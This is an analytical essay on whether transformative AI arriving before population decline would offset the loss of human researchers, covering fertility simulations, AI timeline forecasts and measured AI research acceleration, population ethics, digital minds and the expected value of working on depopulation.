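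Even among the things only people want, the argument applies to some much better than to others. Bakeries and bus routes depend on how many people live nearby. A billion people in cities as dense as today's could have just as many bakeries within walking distance, though villages that lost most of their residents would suffer. AI could help those villages too. If a bus costs $600 a day to run and the fare is $3, the route needs 200 passengers a day to break even, but a driverless minibus that costs $150 a day needs only 50.

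The argument fits treatments for rare diseases best, because their customers are spread across the world and cannot solve the problem by moving closer together. Developing a treatment also requires patients. If only 200 people worldwide have a disease, and they differ in age and in how far it has advanced, a trial may be too small to show whether a drug works, and doctors see too few cases to learn from. AI could design better drugs and make trials more efficient, but it could not supply more patients.

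## Which comes first, population decline or transformative AI

AI can make up for missing researchers and workers only if it arrives before many of them are missing. That leaves a long time for it to arrive, because world population is still growing, and even a sudden change in birth rates would take most of a century to alter it much.

### The population gap by date

Kuruc describes a simulation that shows how slowly population responds to changes in fertility. He and his co-authors start from the UN's baseline and suppose that every country with below-replacement fertility returns to replacement immediately and stays there, which no policy could achieve. World population in 2100 is still only 17% larger than on the baseline, and the gap is smaller in every earlier year. Most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, including about three-quarters of those in the US.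 The UN's projected population peak is 14% higher than the one Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick forecast, so demographers disagree about the peak by nearly as much as the simulated change in fertility raises population in 2100.

The table compares stabilisation with depopulation at five dates.

| Year | Population with stabilisation | Income per person with stabilisation, if there is no AI |
|---|---|---|
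| 2050 | 4% larger | 0.3% higher |
| 2075 | 9% larger | 0.9% higher |
| 2100 | 17% larger | 1.7% higher |
| 2200 | 70% larger | 6% higher |
| 2300 | 160% larger | 12% higher |

Only the 17% figure comes directly from a published simulation, and the population gaps for 2050 and 2075 are rough interpolations. If births in low-fertility countries would otherwise be at 80% of the replacement level, the shortfall is 20% of births in the first generation, 36% in the second and 49% in the third. Adding these up and scaling the total to 17% in 2100 gives the earlier gaps. For the later dates, the table compares the 11 billion people that Spears used as an example of stabilisation on Hear This Idea with Samir KC's central scenario, in which the population falls from 10 billion in 2100 to 4.2 billion in 2300.

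The income column applies Jones's equation with λ = 1, β = 3 and ideas now growing at 1% a year. The calculation treats people as contributing ideas from birth, so it overstates the early gains. The income gaps are smaller than in the earlier comparison of a constant and a shrinking population, because here the decline starts late and KC's population falls by less than half a percent a year. The Spike's steeper decline would widen the gaps after 2100.

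On these figures, the choice between stabilisation and depopulation hardly affects living standards this century, even if AI never does any research. Transformative AI could therefore arrive in 2080 and still come before depopulation had much effect, since the population would be almost as large then as under stabilisation.

### Forecasts of automated research

Most current forecasts are much earlier than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI that an AI company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one of them. The prediction assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the update on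 10 November 2026, and its members wrote it in a hurry because they thought the matter urgent.

The forecasters get the second half of 2027 by extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending company staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Their full model, which also lets AI speed up its own improvement, gives February 2027 with the latest estimate of how fast AI is advancing.

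The group's forecasts have changed so quickly that they are a poor guide to the exact year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later they had brought their forecast for the automation of research forward by a year or more, because the estimated acceleration had a probability below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

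Scott Alexander gives a wider range in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He also separates the date when AI could do most knowledge work from the date when it actually does. He thinks there is an even chance that the gap between them will be less than ten years. The personal computer took about twenty years to spread through the jobs where it was useful, and so far AI has spread faster.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date |
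|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Alexander | AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 50% within ten years of the date above |

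Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other revisions from November, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

These forecasters work on AI or write about it constantly, and people who expect AI to matter less have less reason to publish forecasts. But even if all their forecasts are thirty years too early, a child born today would be in mid-career when AI takes over research, and the population gap would be around 9%. If Alexander's medians are right, AI will be able to do most knowledge work before that child is ten, and will do half of it by the time the child leaves school.

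### What AI has already done in research

The clearest evidence that AI can find new ideas comes from mathematics, where it solved famous open problems in 2026. An OpenAI model has solved a problem that gw (2026) calls "NS" in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. This is apparently the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a proof needs no laboratory and mathematicians or a computer can check it. Solving these problems shows that AI can have new ideas, but it is weaker evidence about how soon AI will run a drug trial.

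The evidence most relevant to the forecasts concerns AI research itself. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. METR analysed the data, and Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years.

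The acceleration may have happened without any help from AI. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated human research at once. This would produce the same kink in the graph. Two indices of AI ability also show no break in trend where the loss data do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR tentatively explains this discrepancy by differences in how well models use additional output.

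Loss also leaves out much of how companies improve their models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

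For METR's other study in November, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

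Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger contribution to the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

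1. AI ability depends on better methods as well as on more computing power. To double overall progress through methods alone, researchers must improve their methods perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If computing power for experiments and labour matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people alone supply.

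Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If either figure is right, AI in effect supplies around nine-tenths of the research labour at Anthropic. That share is inferred from the reported gains, not from a count of tasks, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Still, a tenfold gain within a few years is much larger than the 17% that an impossible rise in fertility would add to world population by 2100.

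nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, responded to METR's study with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If Anthropic was simply late to the same technique, each company has had one speed-up and AI assistance need not explain either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account: three of its four measures show faster progress since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

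This objection weakens the case for 2027 in particular. If it is right, the forecasts from earlier in 2026 look more sensible than the November ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Neither doubt would delay the automation of research to anywhere near the next century.

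### How fast institutions can change

AI that can do research in 2030 will not necessarily transform the economy in 2031. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. A hospital that receives a better diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for the system's mistakes and how doctors should work with it. Research outside software faces similar delays, because scientists have to build equipment, recruit patients and satisfy regulators.

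This seems right, and it is the best reason to distrust forecasts of upheaval before 2030. But population decline would come first only if adoption took a century or more, or if AI stopped improving before it could do most knowledge work. If AI can do that work by 2034 and institutions take twenty years to adopt it, as they did with the personal computer, the change will be well under way around the time of the earliest projected population peak. If they take fifty years, it will still be under way in the 2080s, when the UN expects the peak.

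Slow institutions are also a different problem from a shortage of people. A country with half as many citizens does not need twice as long to change its laws on medical trials. Depopulation would worsen this bottleneck only indirectly, for instance if an older electorate resisted change more. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore give a reason to expect AI's benefits later, but no reason to think a larger population would bring them sooner.

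### The climate argument and its parallel

Spears and Geruso make a similar argument about timing when they discuss climate change. They argue that a smaller population will come too late to help, in reply to the many people who welcome it because it would emit less. On Hear This Idea, Spears compares population to a slow-turning ship. He points out that a child born today will be deciding whether to have children around 2055, and the world needs to cut its emissions much sooner than that.

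In the simulation that Kuruc describes, immediately returning every low-fertility country to replacement fertility would add less than 0.1°C of warming by 2200. The baseline has substantial emissions until 2100 and nearly 3.5°C of warming by then, so this result does not depend on optimism about clean energy.

Critics can use the same argument to say that depopulation comes too late to matter for innovation. If AI takes over research within decades, the population will have barely begun to differ between the two paths by then. The parallel holds arithmetically, since the 17% gap in 2100 applies equally to emissions and ideas. Anyone who uses that gap to reassure environmentalists has to accept it in a debate about AI too.

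Spears and Geruso's climate argument holds even if the world fails to cut emissions in time, but the critics' argument depends on AI taking over research. If emissions continued throughout the 22nd century, the larger population would add at most a third of a degree of warming, and warming would reach about six degrees even with the smaller population. If AI never takes over research, the gap in living standards will keep widening for centuries.

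People can also finish decarbonising the economy, after which an extra person adds no emissions. Research has no such end point, so AI must keep doing it for as long as the population shrinks. If AI can only partly replace people and the number of machines stops growing, the ceiling returns, however early AI arrived. The critics' argument about timing therefore also depends on what kind of AI arrives.

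Part of the climate problem would remain even after emissions stop. Removing the carbon dioxide already in the air takes a fixed amount of labour and equipment, so, as Kuruc notes, a smaller economy would have to spend a larger share of its income on it. A larger population would therefore help in the long run, contrary to what environmentalists expect. But AI could do much of this work, and the size of the economy would then depend less on the number of people.

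### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson worries that population decline could come first. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that falling population will shrink the world economy and nearly stop innovation, perhaps for many centuries, before people have finished developing technologies they will want. One of these technologies is human-level AI, the one that could prevent the pause.

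Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until a peak and then halves every H years forever. Total output after the peak is finite and proportional to H. An economy that had kept growing would produce D × (2^(T/D) − 1) in T years, on the same scale. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

All the innovation after the peak is therefore worth only T more years of growth at the old rate. With D at about 24 years and the peak 30 years away, Hanson gets these totals:

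| Long-run fertility rate | Economy halves every | Innovation still to come, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

Hanson concludes that the world should expect less than a century's worth of further innovation unless AI arrives first. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by then, and that policies to slow AI make it harder.

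His estimate is probably too pessimistic about the size of the economy. He assumes it shrinks as fast as the population, but the survivors keep all existing knowledge. In Jones's model, income per person keeps rising towards its ceiling, so total output falls more slowly than the population and there is more time than he estimates. A reader commenting on the post also suggests that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth as many people, which fits Jones's point about unused talent.

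Even Hanson's figures leave plenty of time for AI to arrive. The economy does not begin to shrink until the 2050s, and with a halving time of 60 years, half of all innovation after the peak comes before about 2115. AI that can replace people cheaply would have to appear by late this century or early in the next. Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI will be able to do most knowledge work by 2045, roughly a decade before Hanson's peak. A ten-year pause in AI development starting now would end well before the peak. Hanson's pause in innovation becomes a serious possibility only if AI research stalls for several decades, or if AI needs so much human help that it declines along with the population.

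### Whether AI would change birth rates

All these comparisons take birth rates as given, but AI could change them. If AI made raising children much easier, the decline might end on its own. Spears allows for this possibility but doubts it for several reasons.

Birth rates have fallen even as washing machines, dishwashers, microwaves and infant formula have made parenting easier. Spears applies the same reasoning to artificial wombs. His own family went through three miscarriages before having two children. He says on Hear This Idea that a machine that replaced pregnancy would have spared them a great deal of grief, but they would still have stopped at two. Pregnancy takes little effort compared with the decades of raising a child that follow. Moorhouse adds that if pregnancy were the main obstacle, far more people would want to adopt.

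Greater wealth may not raise birth rates either. Spears cites a finding that women who won a lottery did not go on to have more children than women who played and lost. Rich countries also have lower birth rates than poor ones. This evidence gives little reason to expect a baby boom if AI raised incomes several times over.

AI could lower births by improving the things that compete with raising children. Spears gives the example of a parent getting up at night to look after a sick child, which is about as unpleasant as it was a century ago, while the cuddle afterwards is about as nice. Meanwhile, work, education and entertainment have improved. AI that offered better games, more interesting company or a more rewarding career would continue this trend. So far, this argument rests on an analogy with older technologies. Most of the fall from five children per woman to a little over two happened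 before chatbots were widely used, so AI cannot have caused it, and the effect of a few years of widespread use would be hard to separate from a decline already under way.

Washing machines are also an imperfect analogy because they save only a few hours a week, while a robot that parents trusted to feed, dress and supervise a child could save most of the day. No country has tried such robots, so the record of household appliances cannot rule out a large effect on birth rates.

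AI might slow depopulation by extending life instead. If people lived to 160 rather than 80 but still had 1.66 children at the same ages, the population would eventually be almost three times as large as it would otherwise be. This one-time gain would offset about a century and a half of the Spike's decline, after which the population would shrink again.

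## The value of additional lives if AI does the inventing

If AI takes over research before the population has fallen much, depopulation will do little harm to living standards, but fewer people will be alive to enjoy them. Spears considers this the most important reason to prefer stabilisation. On Hear This Idea, he described the loss as fewer hugs, fewer nice cups of coffee and fewer pleasant podcasts, because there would be "fewer people doing the enjoying". His argument has three premises:

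1. Future lives will, on average, be good for the people who live them.
2. Other things equal, additional good lives make the world better.
3. AI will not replace the people who would have enjoyed those lives.

The argument counts only what a life is worth to the person living it. As Geruso explains in *Depopulation and Longtermism*, it leaves out any good or harm that person does to others.

The number of lives at stake is large. In the Spike, only 18 to 19 billion people are born after 2100. If people lived to 80 and the population stayed at 11 billion, there would be about 138 million births a year, and total births after 2100 would reach that number by about 2235. With a population that stayed at 4 billion, it would take until about 2470. In either case, everyone born after that date would be an additional life compared with the Spike.

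None of this implies that anyone has a duty to have children. Similarly, it would be good if more people donated a kidney, but nobody should be forced to. Chappell says in *Debate* that he suggested this comparison to Spears and Geruso.

### How prosperity changes the loss

Spears adds that the loss grows if life improves. He imagines two more children who could live an average life in what is now Britain or the United States, either today or 400 years ago. Nearly everyone would choose today for them. If life will be better still in a few centuries, the loss is greater when people are not born to live it.

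AI therefore increases this loss, whereas it reduces the loss from having fewer researchers. In KC's central scenario, the population in 2300 is 11 billion under stabilisation and 4.2 billion under depopulation, a difference of 6.8 billion people. If AI makes the average life 50% better, the wellbeing lost by not having those people also rises by 50%. The loss doesn't change as a proportion, because the smaller population has 62% less total wellbeing however good the average life is.

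Wellbeing probably rises much more slowly than income. Suppose a life is neither good nor bad at $1,000 a year, and wellbeing rises by one unit each time income is multiplied by ten. Someone with $100,000 then has two units and someone with $1 million has three, so AI that made people ten times richer would increase the loss from each missing life by only 50%. Moorhouse also qualifies the claim that life gets better with "unless something goes wrong".

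### Whether additional good lives make the world better

Philosophers call the study of such questions population ethics. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Schliesser's *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023), writes that the field received only sporadic attention until Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984.

The table shows three possible futures in which AI keeps average wellbeing the same whatever the population size. Zero on the wellbeing scale means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

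| Future with AI | People alive | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation at 10 billion | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion |
| Stabilisation at 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 | 32 billion |
| Depopulation | 1 billion | 8 | 8 billion |

On the total view, a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, so stabilisation at 10 billion is best and depopulation is worst. On the average view, only wellbeing per person matters, so the three futures are equally good. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. People who are never born lose nothing, so this view also gives no reason to prefer stabilisation.

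Without AI, the three views would mostly agree that the depopulated world is worse. If a smaller population made fewer discoveries, average wellbeing in that world might be 7, which would be worse on the average view and probably worse for people who will exist anyway. One commenter on *Debate* argues similarly that depopulation is bad on every plausible theory. This argument works only if having fewer people lowers living standards.

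Spears's reply therefore concedes a lot. The argument from new ideas can persuade people who have never thought about population ethics, because almost everyone would like to be richer and healthier, but the argument from additional lives persuades only those who think such lives have value. If AI does the inventing, the case for more people rests mainly on the population ethics that Geruso and Spears set aside in their chapter, and to a lesser extent on fixed costs and demand.

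The concession also affects Spears's claim that stabilisation might in many ways "pay for itself" over the long term, because additional people make others better off. If AI makes the discoveries, that benefit to others offsets much less of the time and money that parents and taxpayers spend raising additional people. The value of those people's own lives then has to justify most of that time and money.

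### Problems with each view

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *Are Children the Future*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes it as a society that reaches the greatest total wellbeing through population growth, at the cost of an unattractively low average. For example, a trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.1 each have a total of 100 billion, more than the 80 billion in the best future in the table. On the total view, a trillion lives barely worth living are therefore better than 10 billion very good ones.

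Geruso and Spears answer that we don't face this choice in the real world, because a larger population is better off both on average and in total. If AI does the inventing, additional people no longer raise the average, but the answer mostly holds. In the table, they don't make anyone's life worse, so one can prefer stabilisation to depopulation without accepting the repugnant conclusion.

A more practical difficulty is that the total view supports growth as well as stabilisation. On this view, 10 billion people are better than 4 billion, and 20 billion would be better still if their lives were as good. Spears and Geruso don't commit to a particular population size. When a commenter asked whether a trillion people would be better than today's population, Chappell replied that people can agree on a direction without agreeing on a target. They can agree, for instance, that giving more to charity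 would be good without thinking that everyone should give until they are as poor as the recipients. That is a good answer to someone who welcomes depopulation, but the value of additional lives still gives no reason to prefer a stable population to a growing one.

The average view has stranger implications. It implies that adding people who suffer at −7 to a world where everyone suffers at −8 is an improvement, because it raises the average. It also implies that adding a very happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly happier.

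Person-affecting views have trouble with the distant future in general. Any major policy affects when couples meet and have children, and therefore who is born. If a policy leaves the people of 2200 poor, they can't complain that it made them worse off, since without it other people would have lived instead. Spears notes that important policies also always change how many people will live. A strict person-affecting view, which gives little reason to worry about depopulation, therefore also gives little reason to worry about what climate change does to people born after 2150.

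Spears and Geruso try to support the second premise with a thought experiment, which Chappell repeats. If half the people you know and love had never existed, you wouldn't miss them, but you are surely right to be glad that they exist. One commenter replies that, by the same reasoning, people should be sad that they don't have twice as many friends. The thought experiment isn't very strong evidence anyway, because someone with a person-affecting view can also be glad about people who already exist.

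A better argument starts from the fact that most people think it would be wrong to create someone who would only ever suffer, even though that person would otherwise not exist. It is then hard to explain why the prospect of a wonderful life is no reason to create someone. Some philosophers accept this asymmetry. On their view, depopulation with AI could be better than stabilisation, because a smaller population contains fewer terrible lives.

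In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf objects that the book's chapter on the value of lives argues for longtermism without using the word. Most of the missing lives are in the distant future, but 6.8 billion of the missing people would be alive in 2300. Geruso and Spears think that the billions of lives lost over the next few centuries should also matter to people who reject the strongest forms of longtermism. The argument depends on the premise that additional lives have value, which someone could accept while caring only about the next 200 years.

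So the second premise is plausible, but many thoughtful people reject it, and the alternatives also have serious problems. The researchers who made the 2022 argument about artificial people discussed below adopted the total view for their analysis but gave it less than a 70% chance of being right.

### Extreme suffering

One commenter on *Debate* objects that the book makes a case for people in general rather than for happy people. Doubling the population would raise the number of people with depression from 280 million to 560 million, and the number of suicides a year from 700,000 to 1.4 million. Twice as many people would live in war zones or be tortured.

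These figures don't contradict the first premise, which is about the average life. The 280 million people with depression are about 3.5% of the world's population, and doubling the population would also double the number of people without depression. Most people seem glad to be alive and try to stay alive, which is some evidence that their lives are good for them.

The objection is stronger if the worst lives are much worse than ordinary lives are good. Suppose 99% of people have a wellbeing of 8. The average is then negative only if the remaining 1% average below −792, making their lives about a hundred times as bad as the others are good. Some people think extreme pain is that bad. Others believe that no number of good lives can make up for one life of torture, but that implies an empty world is better than any world with a single torture victim.

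AI could weaken this objection by finding cures for depression and for painful conditions such as cluster headaches. But it could also help a cruel government stay in power. The argument from additional lives therefore depends on AI being used well, even if it doesn't depend on people making discoveries.

### Harm to animals

People also eat animals, most of which live on factory farms. The forum topic page *Population ethics* lists a December 2024 post by Ben Smith, who argues that successful efforts to raise birth rates would cause so much animal suffering that they would do more harm than good. Someone can believe that every human life is good and still accept this, because the harm falls on animals. The objection is to the "other things equal" condition in the second premise.

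Spears shares the concern about animals but thinks the remedy is to reduce the harm each person does. His example is China, where particle air pollution fell by more than half in the decade or so after 2013 while the population grew by about 50 million. This is good evidence that policy can matter more than population size, but it doesn't show that an additional person is harmless in the meantime. China reduced its pollution by closing coal plants and enforcing rules on producers. Reducing harm to animals would require similar changes, which are not guaranteed.

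Timing helps Spears's case here, as it does with emissions. If cheap cultivated meat ended factory farming by 2100, the population gap would be only 17% by then, and nearly all of the additional people would live afterwards. If factory farming lasted until 2300, many billions of additional people would have eaten its products. AI research could bring cultivated meat sooner, so this objection may matter least in the futures where AI does the inventing.

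Wild animals make the calculation much harder. Human activity reduces the number of wild animals, so if most insects and fish have bad lives, additional people might prevent more suffering than they cause. Another commenter replies that having children would be a very inefficient way to reduce the number of insects. People also like to restore natural habitats, so a larger population might not reduce insect numbers at all. Anyone who gives much weight to insects can't be confident whether an additional human life is good or bad overall.

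### Artificial people and the long-run total

Only the third premise concerns AI directly. In November 2022, two researchers argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that today's birth rates will hardly affect how many people live in the long run, because most future people will be artificial. They had in mind uploaded copies of human minds and people created inside virtual worlds.

Such people could live in places too hostile for human bodies, take up much less space and experience time faster. Creating another one could cost little, and they might never die. Their number would depend on how many simulations someone chose to run, and hardly at all on how many babies were born in the 21st century. The researchers estimated a more than 50% chance that this technology will exist within a thousand years, and concluded that the effects of higher birth rates should last no more than a few centuries.

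They then argued from expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability. Even if artificial people have only a 10% chance of ever existing, there could be so many of them that they make up most of the expected future population. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 10 trillion artificial people and a 90% chance that only 100 billion more humans will ever live. The expected number of future people is 1,000 billion + 90 billion, or 1,090 billion, of whom 92% are artificial. A policy that added 10% to the number of humans in the second case would raise the expected total by 9 billion, or less than 1%.

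They also expected the human population to converge even without artificial people. Resources are finite, so if humanity eventually grows to the limit, higher birth rates now only mean that it gets there sooner. But they allowed that a future generation might fix the population near whatever size suited the people then alive, in which case a larger population at that moment could become permanent.

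On this argument, the missing human lives are a small share of all future lives, which matters when comparing depopulation with other problems. But a share of less than 1% can still be 9 billion people. If their lives would have been good, each missing life is a loss on the total view, however many artificial people live later.

In the comments on *Debate*, a colleague of Spears and Geruso raises a different doubt about the long-run total of human lives. Suppose it takes 200 billion human lives' worth of progress to invent a technology that soon causes extinction. About 120 billion people have been born so far. A larger population would get through the remaining 80 billion lives sooner, but the same number of people would live in the end. The colleague calls the example oversimplified and still leans towards thinking depopulation is bad.

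If AI does the inventing, that helps Spears's argument, because the date of the dangerous technology doesn't depend on how many people are alive. A world with twice as many people until that date has twice as many lives, instead of the same number in half the time.

### Whether AI can enjoy anything

Artificial people can replace human wellbeing only if they have experiences. On Hear This Idea, Spears said that if AI turns out to be good at enjoying things "in a morally relevant way, then great", but otherwise people are still needed, because good experiences require someone to have them. The draft chapter makes the same concession more strongly, saying that if humanity could hand over to AI systems that experience wellbeing, depopulation "might be no big deal. But are you sure?"

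Many specialists expect AI systems to have subjective experiences much sooner than a thousand years from now. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of such experiences. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050 and a 65% chance by 2100. Assuming the first one appeared by 2040, the experts expected digital minds to have the same total capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans within five years. By comparison, an immediate return to replacement fertility would add about 1.7 billion people by 2100.

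Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which the median date was 2050 for both AI researchers and the American public. This agreement only modestly supports that date, since neither group has a reliable test for experience.

Even if digital minds have a capacity for wellbeing, their lives could be bad. The experts leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives overall, but did not agree. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that a fast digital mind could fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours, which could mean an enormous amount of happiness or suffering.

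Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything, so even billions of them might have no wellbeing.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to weigh the evidence on whether AI systems are conscious. It combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon and whether it represents itself. The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. The evidence against consciousness was much weaker for language models than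 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Better AI may not resolve the disagreement. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calculates the probability that current AI systems are conscious under different assumptions about which level of description matters, such as a system's behaviour or its detailed structure. Given the same optimistic reading of the evidence, the probability is 79% under one set of assumptions and 10% under another. More capable systems will meet more of the indicators of consciousness, but only at some levels, so people who think other levels matter will have little reason to change their minds.

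Specialists are more likely to attribute consciousness to future AI systems than to current ones. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers of 247 people recruited through two conferences on consciousness. Only 6% said that some current AI systems are conscious, while 39% said that some future ones will be. The question had no option for undecided respondents.

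*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the biological objection to AI consciousness that current AI systems lack the bodies, evolutionary history and physical organisation associated with consciousness in animals. This objection counts less against an uploaded mind that copies the organisation of a human brain. Caviola and Saad's experts likewise thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, although they expected other AI systems to come first.

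The expected-value step still holds if we doubt that artificial people would be conscious. In the earlier example, if the chance of 10 trillion artificial people with experiences were 1% instead of 10%, they would still make up half of all expected future people. But there would also be a 99% chance that humans are the only people whose lives could be good. If they are, Spears's third premise is true and nothing makes up for the missing lives.

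Even if AI systems do have good experiences, this doesn't make additional human lives less valuable on the total view. A world with happy AI systems and 10 billion happy people contains more wellbeing than one with the same AI systems and 1 billion happy people. Spears and Geruso therefore concede more than the total view requires when they say that depopulation might be no big deal in that case.

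However, people and AI systems could compete for energy and materials. If the electricity and land that support one person could support a thousand equally happy digital minds, the total view would favour the digital minds. Anyone who still wanted a large human population would need a reason other than wellbeing to value human lives in particular.

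## Whether to work on depopulation as a hedge

Someone can expect AI to take over research and still want a few people to study depopulation in case it doesn't. Transformative AI may come decades later than most forecasts suggest, governments may restrain it, or it may stall when it can do most but not all of a researcher's work. In any of these cases, a population that halves every century could still run short of ideas. It would then help to already know why people have so few children and what might change that.

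### The argument from uncertainty

Geruso and Spears have "a high degree of scientific certainty" that world population will begin to shrink within the lifetime of today's children, but they are much less sure that it will keep shrinking for centuries. In his overview of their chapter, Geruso calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty", and argues that the possibility is enough to make understanding it urgent. Chappell applies the same reasoning to AI in *Debate*. AI might do the work of the missing people, he writes, but "we surely don't want to gamble the future of civilization on that."

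Two campaigners for higher birth rates gave a similar answer in 2022. They had posted a warning about "demographic collapse" on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter objected that AI would probably make the collapse irrelevant. The campaigners replied that AI might solve the problem, but that one could say the same about "pretty much anything", including climate change and the danger that AI itself causes human extinction.

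They were right that a possible rescue is no reason to ignore a problem, but their comparison understates the AI objection. Another commenter answered that AI is more likely to reduce the need for workers than to solve either of those other problems. It is much more likely, because companies are building AI largely to do people's work. The value of the hedge depends on how likely AI is to make up for missing people.

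### What the hedge is worth

Let V be the good that $1 million of work on depopulation would do if progress went on depending on people. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI makes population irrelevant to progress. The work would then keep some of its value, because additional lives might still matter for their own sake. If it keeps a tenth, its expected value is

0.2V + 0.8 × 0.1V = 0.28V

The same $1 million could pay for work on AI, such as making it safe. Suppose this work does an amount of good W if transformative AI comes and none otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.8W, which is more than the 0.28V from work on depopulation whenever W is more than 0.35V. AI is therefore the better use of the money even if work on it does only a little over a third as much good in the future it is meant for as work on depopulation does in its own.

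With a chance p that AI makes population irrelevant, and a share k of the value that survives if it does, work on AI is better when

W/V > (1 − p)/p + k

The table shows how large W/V must be for AI work to win.

| Chance that AI makes population irrelevant | Depopulation work then keeps nothing | Keeps a tenth | Keeps half | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
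| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

For people who are fairly confident about AI, the threshold depends more on their ethics than on their exact forecast. Raising p from 80% to 95% lowers the threshold from 0.35 to 0.15, while raising k from 0.1 to 1 lifts it from 0.35 to 1.25. On the total view, k might well be near 1, and on a person-affecting view it is close to zero.

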